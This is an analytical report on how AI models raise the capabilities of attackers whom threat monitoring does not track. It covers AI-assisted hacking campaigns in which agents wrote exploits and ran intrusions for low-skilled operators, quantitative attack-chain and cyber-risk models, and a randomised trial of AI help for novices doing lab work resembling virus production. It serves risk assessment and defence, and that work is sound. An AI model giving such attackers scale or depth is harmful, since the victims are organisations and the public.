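# How AI raises the capabilities of attackers that threat monitoring was not built to track

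## Whom threat monitoring watches for, and what uplift means

Threat monitoring means finding people who are preparing an attack before they carry it out. Police forces, intelligence services and computer security firms do it, and more recently so do the companies that run AI models. None of them can watch everyone, so each decides whom to watch using rules of thumb about what a dangerous attacker looks like. AI models can write software, explain technical subjects and complete long tasks on instruction, so they can help people who fit none of those rules work faster and with more skill.

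Over about five weeks in early 2026, a hacking campaign compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, using custom software so extensive and varied that investigators would normally have attributed it to a well-funded team. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post from Amazon's security staff, attributes the campaign to one Russian-speaking person or a very small group, of low to medium skill, who used commercial AI services to write the tools.

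### Four assumptions about attackers

A monitoring assumption is a belief about dangerous actors that shapes who gets watched and which signals count. Four matter here: that dangerous people have ties to known groups, that skilled attacks come from well-resourced attackers, that serious attacks need many people, and that preparation takes long enough for someone to notice. All four were reasonable, though at least one had begun to weaken before AI played much of a role.

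Police and intelligence services rely most on connections between suspects. An investigator who knows one member of a group can find the others through calls, meetings and money, and even people who seem to act alone often turn out to have associates. *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reviewed a handful of cases against very young British suspects. In three cases police had arrested pairs, in two the suspect had apparently been plotting with others online, and in only one did the suspect look isolated.

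MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has nevertheless been moving away from this assumption for years. Its head, Ken McCallum, said in October 2024 that lone individuals indoctrinated online made up most of the terrorist threat. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that he also said in that speech that more than a third of MI5's top-priority investigations in the previous month had some connection to organised groups abroad. By the following year, investigators were focusing mainly on individuals and small groups, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*. In October 2026 McCallum said that al-Qaeda and ISIS still direct and inspire attacks, and that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old right-wing extremist. That case helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism,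 warns MI5 chief*. A link to a known group is still a good reason to investigate someone, but MI5 can no longer rule people out because they lack one.

Security firms rely more on skill. To work out who was behind an intrusion, they infer the attacker's resources from the quality of the attack, which this report calls the sophistication signal. The inference made sense because good tools were expensive to maintain. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, on accounts it has shut down, describes how a spy group used to build a custom toolkit, use it until defenders learned to recognise it, and then have to build another. Few attackers outside governments could afford to do that many times. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still attributes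 three quarters of attacks on the country's infrastructure to hostile states. AI companies make a related assumption when they concentrate their safeguards on novices, since an organisation with its own experts presumably needs a model less.

Anthropic now holds that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. That seems a little too strong. The company chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how often sophistication misleads analysts about who is responsible. In AWS's case, the amount of software was misleading, but analysts learned a good deal about the attacker from the quality of the code, which broke on unusual inputs and was full of comments that merely repeated function names. Anthropic itself connected one set of accounts to Russian state espionage through the operators' language, methods and choice of targets, all of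 which remain useful evidence when AI supplies the skill.

The assumption that attacks take many people is useful to police and intelligence services, because a plot with twenty members produces messages to intercept and twenty people who might talk. In computer intrusion, it reflected a real shortage. Anthropic says such operations used to be limited by the supply of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and the supply of people able to use them. Both limits have loosened. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security firm, describes a single operator who compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators recovered 1,088 instructions typed by the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI ran in response, about five per instruction. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks*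 (2026) reports that in October 2026 a researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker with AI agents break into the websites of more than 100 companies for a few thousand dollars. These are all computer attacks, so they do not show that AI can replace the people who would build a physical weapon. Some physical attacks, such as stabbings, never required helpers.

Finally, threat monitoring depends on having time to detect a plot before the attack. According to techUK, MI5 and the police disrupted 19 late-stage attacks between the start of 2020 and the autumn of 2025, and intervened in hundreds of less developed threats. Monitors can stop a plot at a late stage only if its earlier stages left something to detect, and the figure of 19 covers only plots that someone detected. AI companies also depend on time, because banning an account does the most good while the operation is still under way.

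Detecting a threat also does little good if no one acts on it. In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. 5 Essex Chambers' *Southport Inquiry’s first Report published* reports that the public inquiry found the risk he posed was apparent well before the attack. Agencies had recorded and shared information poorly. The rules also had a gap that was unrelated to AI. CBS News' *U.K. knife attack that killed 3 girls in Taylor Swift-themed dance class* reports that it was unclear whether Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme, should take on people with a fascination for violence but no fixed ideology.

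AI does shorten some stages of an attack. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Whole campaigns still take much longer. The firewall campaign ran for more than five weeks, and the attacker left plans and victims' data on an open server where outsiders could find them. An outside observer may therefore still have weeks to notice an attacker, even though each victim has only a few hours.

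The monitoring bodies are aware of the problem. Reuters' *MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that McCallum's 2026 speech covered Iran, Russia and the development of AI. MI5 now has an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which an expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) welcomed.

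### Uplift and its baseline

How far AI upsets any of these assumptions depends on what it adds to what an attacker could already do. This addition is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the internet and ordinary tools alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it most fully, as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over open documents, search engines and common software.

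Under that definition, the amount of uplift depends mostly on the baseline. If a person using AI is compared with a person who has no resources at all, the measured uplift includes everything they could have found in a library. Company safety thresholds use similar wording, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one for using the phrase "material uplift" to non-experts without defining how much is material.

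Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

H is how well people do with conventional tools, and HAI is how well they do with the AI-assisted version of those tools. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model wastes people's time or misleads them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

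Uplift measured as a ratio can mislead on its own. Suppose 2 in 100 novices finish a task with a search engine and 10 in 100 finish it with a model, an uplift of 5. If the figures for trained people are 60 and 90, their uplift is only 1.5, but the model adds 30 successes per hundred attempts, compared with 8 among novices. The ratio is the better guide to whether a new kind of person has become dangerous. Estimating how many more attacks to expect requires the difference in success rates and the number of people in each group who would try.

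If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned someone incapable into a viable threat, and they want such cases to receive the closest scrutiny. The idea is sound, but small trials can trigger the flag by chance. If none of 20 people in the comparison group succeeds, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as about 14 per cent, and one lucky success in the AI group would make the ratio infinite.

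The framework also calls for testing the AI by itself, which is especially relevant to monitoring. If the model does as well alone as it does with a person, the person's ability no longer affects the result, and an investigator can learn little about the attacker from the skill of the attack.

In its threat reports, Anthropic uses "uplift" differently, to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. A real crime has no comparison group, so investigators have to judge how much harm the same person would have caused without AI.

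### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic breaks uplift into three dimensions, which are worth separating because an attacker can gain a lot in one and almost nothing in another. Speed is how quickly an attacker completes an attack, which affects whether anyone has time to notice it. Scale is how many targets one attacker can handle; attacking many targets used to require many people. One group that Anthropic tracked used its access to a single software company to take data belonging to roughly 200 of the company's customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work on at least part of the operation.

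Depth is how far an attacker can get with a difficult task or a well-defended target. The person behind the firewall campaign had great scale but very little depth. AWS found that this person could not debug a failed attempt or improvise when the standard approach did not work, and moved on whenever a target was properly defended. A French-speaking activist, also in Anthropic's report, showed more depth when going after European political parties and media in the spring of 2026. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four sites. But the activist had also built a custom scanning tool, so may not have been a beginner.

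More scale means more victims among organisations with weak passwords and exposed systems, but basic security still protects the rest. More depth would let untrained people attack targets that were once within reach of only states and the best criminal groups. It would also damage the sophistication signal more than scale would.

### From model knowledge to harm

Claims about dangerous AI often use a model's knowledge as evidence of what an attacker will achieve. That inference depends on four separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

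| Step | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can the model produce the dangerous information? | Benchmarks, experts grading answers |
| Use | What can a person do with it, compared with ordinary tools? | Controlled trials |
| Success | Does the attack work on a real target? | Investigations, attackers' own logs |
| Harm | How much damage follows? | Losses, casualties, disruption |

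Most testing by AI companies has examined only the answers their models give. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Google's check on weapons risks, in which experts judged whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Red-teaming, where testers try to coax harmful answers out of a model, typically ends as soon as such an answer appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could have acted on it. Estimated capability is what an actor could do with AI, as judged from results like these, expert opinion and forecasts. Realised capability is what people with AI have completed, in a trial or in the world.

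Researchers running trials cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safe stand-in tasks and hope that performance carries over to the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues would require evidence that it does. They suggest, as an example, that results on one task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, a modest threshold that could still leave most of the variation unexplained.

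The firewall campaign shows how far an attacker's results can fall short of the knowledge AI provides. The AI produced technically accurate plans, which the attacker used to get into hundreds of devices. The attacker then failed repeatedly against systems whose owners had installed their updates. The attacker also stole complete sets of credentials from several organisations and targeted their backup servers, which AWS interpreted as likely preparation for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). AWS did not report that any ransomware followed.

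Agents, meaning AI models that run tools and take many steps with little direction, can leave a person less to do in the middle of this sequence. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes over 1,000 agent sessions that researchers recovered from one attacker's server. He often typed only vague requests, and the agent found the weaknesses, wrote the code and checked that it worked. When the person does so little, testing the model alone comes much closer to testing the attack.

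### Untracked actors and known organisations

An untracked actor is a person or small group that no monitoring body had reason to watch before the attack. A known organisation is a state service, criminal group or terrorist group that at least one such body already monitors. By this definition, the Southport killer was not an untracked actor, because several agencies had dealt with him and had grounds for concern. They failed in how they used that information, which better detection of strangers would not have fixed.

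Untracked attackers can also be skilled. Cisco's Talos research group studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that people of all skill levels were using AI to develop attacks. An experienced programmer with no record and a new grievance may gain more from a model than a novice does, and neither would be on a watch list.

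Some groups fall in between. ShinyHunters is a well-known criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for keeping it private, but the suspected affiliates Anthropic caught used their own tools and routines, so an investigator could not have identified them just by knowing the group's name. In another case, an espionage operation run from Changsha, China, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their agents gathered material that matched the interests of a state intelligence service, but Anthropic does not name any state body that employed them.

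## Models of how access and speed change who can do harm

Whether AI helps unknown attackers more than it helps organisations already being monitored depends on what each lacks. To compare them on one scale, researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each, and ask which steps AI changes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents.

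### Attack chains

An attack chain is a series of steps that must all succeed. If each p is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have worked, the chance of completing the whole attack is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Attacks that require many steps usually fail, even when no single step is very hard. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe a ten-person criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware, without help from AI. They estimate that the group has a 60 per cent chance of getting in, 50 per cent of running its code, 70 per cent of gaining administrator rights and 65 per cent of spreading to other machines. Most of the remaining steps are easier, yet the group completes only 6.4 per cent of its attacks.

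In an illustrative example, an attack has four steps that depend on knowledge and one that depends on skilled hands, such as laboratory work. A novice has a 30 per cent chance of completing each knowledge step and a 10 per cent chance of completing the hands-on step, so the whole attack succeeds about 0.08 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1). AI improves the novice's chances only at the knowledge steps.

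| Attacker | Each knowledge step | Hands-on step | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.3, rising to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08% | 4.1% | 50 | 4.0 |
| Trained individual | 0.5, rising to 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.5% | 16.4% | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| Organisation | 0.8, rising to 0.9 | 0.6 | 24.6% | 39.4% | 1.6 | 14.8 |

The novice has by far the larger relative uplift (the ratio), but the organisation has more than three times the novice's absolute uplift (the difference). Even perfect knowledge could raise the novice's chance of success to only 10 per cent, because the hands-on step would still fail nine times in ten.

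The ratio does not reflect that ceiling, because the chance of succeeding at the hands-on work is the same with and without AI and so cancels out. A novice with a one-in-a-million chance of success at the laboratory bench would show the same fiftyfold uplift, so a large ratio in a test of knowledge can occur even when there is almost no danger.

The trained individual, such as a technician with a grievance and no record, is the hardest case for threat monitoring because this person gains nearly as much in absolute terms as the organisation does, yet nobody has a reason to watch them.

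One attempt by the organisation adds 0.148 expected successes and one by a novice adds 0.040, so novices account for more of the increase once there are about four willing novices for every organisation. An organisation's attack may do far more damage than a novice's, which would raise organisations' share of the added harm.

The ceiling matters much more in biology than in computing. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into six stages and judge information to be the main barrier at only one. The other five depend on materials, practised skill, or getting past screening and surveillance. AI can work on nearly every step of a computer attack.

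Anterola and colleagues also warn that the physical barriers are weakening as laboratory automation and biological design tools improve. If automation raised the novice's chance of succeeding at the hands-on work from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of completing the attack with AI would triple to 12.3 per cent. The next section covers controlled trials, which can test how much the hands-on work holds novices back today.

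### Speed

An attacker who works faster can try more often. At a 4 per cent chance per attempt, someone with time for two attempts has a 7.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With fifty attempts the chance is 87 per cent, although the attacker is no more skilled.

That calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. This is reasonable for someone breaking into many companies, since some will have weak defences, but much less so for laboratory work. If the novice's 10 per cent means that one novice in ten has the necessary skill, the other nine will still fail on their fiftieth attempt. Extra attempts mostly help attackers who fail because of the target's defences rather than their own lack of skill.

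Anterola and colleagues suggest that when AI works at machine speed, the number of attacks may come to depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. But in Murray and colleagues' model, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, because more attacks require more infrastructure and attract more police attention.

That judgement dates from late 2025 and now looks too cautious for some attackers. In the model's baseline, a group of ten carries out 200 attacks a year. The person or small group behind the 2026 firewall campaign compromised more than 600 devices in about five weeks. Breaking into a firewall is only the start of an attack, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

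Faster preparation also leaves less time for anyone to notice a plot. Suppose, again for illustration, that monitors have a 5 per cent chance of noticing a plot each week. A plot that takes 20 weeks to prepare would escape notice 36 per cent of the time, and one that takes four weeks, 81 per cent. AI that saved those 16 weeks would more than double the plotter's chance of reaching the attack, even if it only made the steps faster.

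Real detection is less regular than that. Police may learn of a plot from a single purchase or a worried relative, and faster preparation does not help a plotter who still has to make that purchase or who lives with that relative. Cybersecurity specialists consulted by Murray and colleagues similarly said that speed helps intruders at the steps where they are most exposed, but matters less against automated defences, which react as quickly as the attacker moves. On that reasoning, attackers' speed is mainly a problem for monitors who rely on people to read alerts and open investigations.

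The two effects of speed can also work against each other, because more attempts leave more traces. If each attempt had a 3 per cent chance of exposure, the risk would be 6 per cent after two attempts and 78 per cent after fifty. An attacker who uses AI to prepare one attack quickly is harder to catch than one who uses it to attack many targets. The formulas of Murray and colleagues and of Anterola and colleagues have no term for elapsed time, so neither can show how much warning monitors would lose.

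### A quantitative model of cyber misuse

Murray and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on these effects. They modelled nine kinds of computer attack and expressed the risk from each as expected damage per year:

Risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One model estimates that ransomware attacks on small firms would do about $102 million in damage a year if the attackers did not use AI. It multiplies 10 groups by 200 attacks each a year, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. It then estimates how AI would change each factor. The model divides attackers into five tiers, adapted from a scale by the research institute RAND.

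| Tier | Attacker | Attacks modelled | Risk with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Phishing that leads to invoice fraud | Rose most |
| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; phishing for passwords to sell | Rose |
| 3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Rose, except against large firms |
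| 4 | A leading hacking institution, such as a state unit | Sabotage of a smaller and of a larger power utility | Rose |
| 5 | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Fell |

Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular problems from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Each person made 50 estimates, giving a range and a reason for every one. The specialists then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

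For all nine scenarios, the team also prompted copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human specialist checked these simulated experts' answers for implausible values. Where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

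The amateur phishing scenario showed the largest uplift. The simulated experts reasoned that AI already wrote convincing personal emails and could gather information about the recipients. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the model's measurements hardly cover this scenario.

Murray and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's tier and the amount of uplift, but their design could hardly have revealed one because no two tiers attempt the same attack. For example, amateurs send phishing emails, while states steal weapons designs. A difference in uplift between tiers might therefore come from the attacker, the target or the method.

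The study varied the target while keeping the attacker the same. With AI, more groups attacked small firms with ransomware, while the number attacking large firms barely changed. The pattern was less clear for power utilities. AI drew relatively more attackers to large utilities, but successful attacks on them rose by less than those on small utilities. This is weak evidence that AI gives attackers scale more readily than depth.

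Modelled risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time could mislead skilled operators and slow them down. There was also a statistical cause. The no-AI estimates had long upper tails, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower ranges. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is:

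mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely value is 10 and the range runs from 0 to 100, the mean is 23. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 20 lowers the mean to 11, even though the most likely value is still 10. The fall in espionage risk is therefore poor evidence that AI hindered spies.

The human specialists disagreed about who would gain from AI. Some doubted that it would bring many new people into ransomware, because the main obstacle is being accepted by a criminal network. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code. Another argument was that AI would help the weaker established groups most, but that this might not add much crime. The top eight sellers of access to hacked networks accounted for 80 per cent of listings, and the specialists thought ransomware was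 probably just as concentrated.

These results describe AI that newer models have overtaken. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI able to solve every problem in both benchmarks, and total risk was again much higher. Anterola and colleagues report that the best score on Cybench was about 93 per cent by mid-2026, so for the steps tied to that benchmark, the perfect-score scenario is now the closer match to current AI.

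Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use all of an AI model's capabilities, without safeguards. Anterola and colleagues included access in their calculation. They guessed that if a company offered a model only to vetted customers, the risk from the lowest tier of attackers would fall to 0.1 per cent of its level under public access, because amateurs rarely pass identity checks. The risk from the top tier would fall only to 9 per cent, since a state can pose as a legitimate customer. These guesses show how vetting could keep out amateurs while still letting in the organisations that intelligence services already watch.

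Their estimate of total harm should be treated with more caution. They calculated that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage, with 73 per cent coming from the two lowest tiers. Most of that comes from the number of attempts. In the phishing scenario, for example, AI-assisted attempts succeed 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, but there are 16 million of them.

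The two highest tiers add only about $0.25 billion because the calculation counts just the extra attempts that AI makes possible, and it assumes that at those tiers most of these attempts come from less skilled newcomers who fail. It leaves out any improvement in the attacks that states already carry out, so the small figure doesn't show that states gain almost nothing.

### Lone actors, groups, insiders and states in biology

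In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of research on biological misuse, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect uplift to vary with the type of attacker. They say lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but still lack the expertise and practical skill to carry out the work. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment.

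Laboratory insiders can get around the identity checks, authorisation and monitoring that would stop an outsider, so restrictions built into an AI model do less to hold them back. They resemble the trained individual in the worked example, for whom the hands-on step was not the main obstacle.

States have the least to gain in relative terms because they are already highly capable. Chan and colleagues add that a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. The organisation's 1.6-fold gain follows the same pattern.

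Chan and colleagues also think that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If so, a study that recruits only novices could miss the untracked people who gain most.

Chan and colleagues support their account with argument rather than measurement. They call for evaluations that report uplift separately for each type of user, and warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer analysis and laboratory work. Their argument can be right about biology even if Murray and colleagues' finding holds for computer attacks, because hands-on work limits a lone actor far more in a laboratory than at a keyboard.

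### How much depends on the assumptions

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the exact overall chance if each one takes account of the steps before it. Most current risk models instead assume that their estimates are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it. Measuring these connections is laborious because five estimates form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

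In the worked example, suppose the novice's 0.3 means that three novices in ten can manage all four knowledge steps and the other seven can manage none. The chance of success without AI is then 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.1) instead of 0.08 per cent. If AI raises the three in ten to eight in ten, the chance becomes 8 per cent. Relative uplift falls from 50 times to 2.7 times, while the absolute gain rises only from 4 percentage points to 5. The same assumption cuts the organisation's gain from 14.8 points to 6, only slightly more than the novice's.

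*MATRA* (2026), a method for rating threats to AI agents, gives the whole chain the likelihood of its weakest step instead of multiplying the likelihoods of all the steps. Under that rule, AI does not raise the novice's chance of success, because the hands-on step was already the weakest. The rule would be correct if the one novice in ten who can do the laboratory work could also do everything else. The same step estimates can therefore produce a relative uplift of anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on how often the same people have all the skills, but the novice's chance of success never exceeds 10 per cent.

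Only another way of completing the hands-on step would raise that ceiling. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack have several possible routes, and that simply multiplying the probabilities of each step then understates the risk. If three independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of success, someone who could try them all would complete the step 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 per cent for someone with the money or time for only one.

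Anterola and colleagues compare the formula's result with the results of a simulation. Multiplying their step estimates for an attack on a company network gives a success rate of 8.4 per cent, but Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of that kind in 6 runs out of 10, about seven times as often. They call the gap an open question. The comparison is not a direct test of the formula, because most of the step values match the ones Murray and colleagues gave for criminals working without AI, while an AI model carried out the simulated attack. The simulation also gave the model a fixed way in, which a real attacker would have to find.

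Small errors in the inputs compound when the probabilities are multiplied together. If AI raised the novice's chance of success at each knowledge step to 0.7 instead of 0.8, the final chance would be 2.4 per cent. If it raised each to 0.9, the final chance would be 6.6 per cent, nearly three times as high. Using simulated experts adds a further problem that Jackson and colleagues describe as circular, since the systems estimating the danger are of the same kind as those under assessment.

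Murray and colleagues scaled up their ransomware figures to all the criminals they thought were active and got $600 million a year in ransom payments, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This is a limited check on their figures, because twice as many groups making half as many attacks each would give the same total. The total therefore can't show whether a crime wave comes from a few busy groups or many occasional attackers, which is the distinction that matters to police.

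The number of willing attackers is the least certain input. The simulated experts' most likely estimate was that AI would raise the number of ransomware groups in the small-firm scenario from 10 to about 12, with a range of about 4 to 58. If nobody attempted a particular attack before AI, there is no starting number of attackers to multiply.

Almost every starting number is missing for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated modern attempts are so rare that their frequency is effectively zero, and that nobody has observed a complete attack from which to estimate the chance of success. They therefore decline to give a risk figure. Jackson and colleagues contrast such models with flood models, which insurers can check against records of past floods. However, the dates of some AI forecasts have since passed, and a later section compares those forecasts with what happened.

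Even for computer crime, AI's uplift is becoming harder to measure. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, investigators will see fewer attacks that clearly did not involve it, and they will eventually have no baseline for judging uplift. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to recruit people and test them with and without AI. Such tests can measure what volunteers are able to do, but not how many people outside the trial want to do harm.

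## Controlled trials with novices

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups and give only one group AI. If the groups' results differ by more than luck would explain, the AI is the likely cause. Trials are the most direct way to measure uplift, and so far the results depend heavily on the task. AI helped novices a great deal when they answered biology questions at a computer, but in a real laboratory its measured effect on whether they finished the work was so small that the true effect could be zero.

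### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial to date. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025.

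The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that had only the internet and 77 to a group that also had AI. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. These versions ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group. Nobody in either group could email an expert or post a question on a forum.

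The tasks used safe materials but together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task, a warm-up, was to measure small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no method, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

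Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure. Five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | Internet and AI (of 77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
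| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The clearest sign that AI helped came in cell culture, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80 per cent against 62.5) and less likely to arise by chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. However, Hong and colleagues compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the odds that at least one would show a gap this large by chance.

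Because few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing those results. Using this model, they estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent.

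Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and behind only at the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. AI seems to have helped novices get started and make progress, without clearly increasing the number who finished.

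### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The actual rates were far below these figures and well below forecasters' predictions. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

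AI could therefore have cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6, so the trial does not show that it was useless. The trial gives a clearer picture of the absolute difference, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A jump from one novice in fifteen to one in four, for example, is very unlikely with the models of mid-2025.

Completing the core tasks was much easier than making a dangerous virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to buy or set up anything. They did not have to use the product of one task in the next, and the cloning was simpler than real cloning often is. The researchers also lowered the amount of virus needed to pass, after the trial had ended but before they knew which samples came from which group. But participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while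 a determined attacker could keep going for longer.

The figures also help show whether the same people tend to succeed at every step, a problem raised by the attack-chain models. In the internet group, 18 per cent completed the cloning and 12 per cent produced virus. Five of the nine people who produced virus also completed the cloning, so 6.6 per cent of the group did both, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that multiplying average success rates understates what the most able novices can do.

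Some of that ability was general. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but people with slightly more biology experience were not. An agency that looked only for biological training would miss people who reason well but lack that training.

### Why the help fell short

The participants' conversations with the models show that the AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes on cloning, where people needed it to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals. AI users sent in their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. An experienced biologist might have noticed the mistakes, but beginners had little to check the AI's answers against.

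Some skills are also hard to explain in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a careful hand movement or recognise a healthy cell after seeing one. The models could have examined photographs of the participants' work, but about 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

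Participants who used the AI heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture than those who used it lightly, so using it more would not necessarily have helped. The skill may be knowing what to ask, which four hours of general training did not teach.

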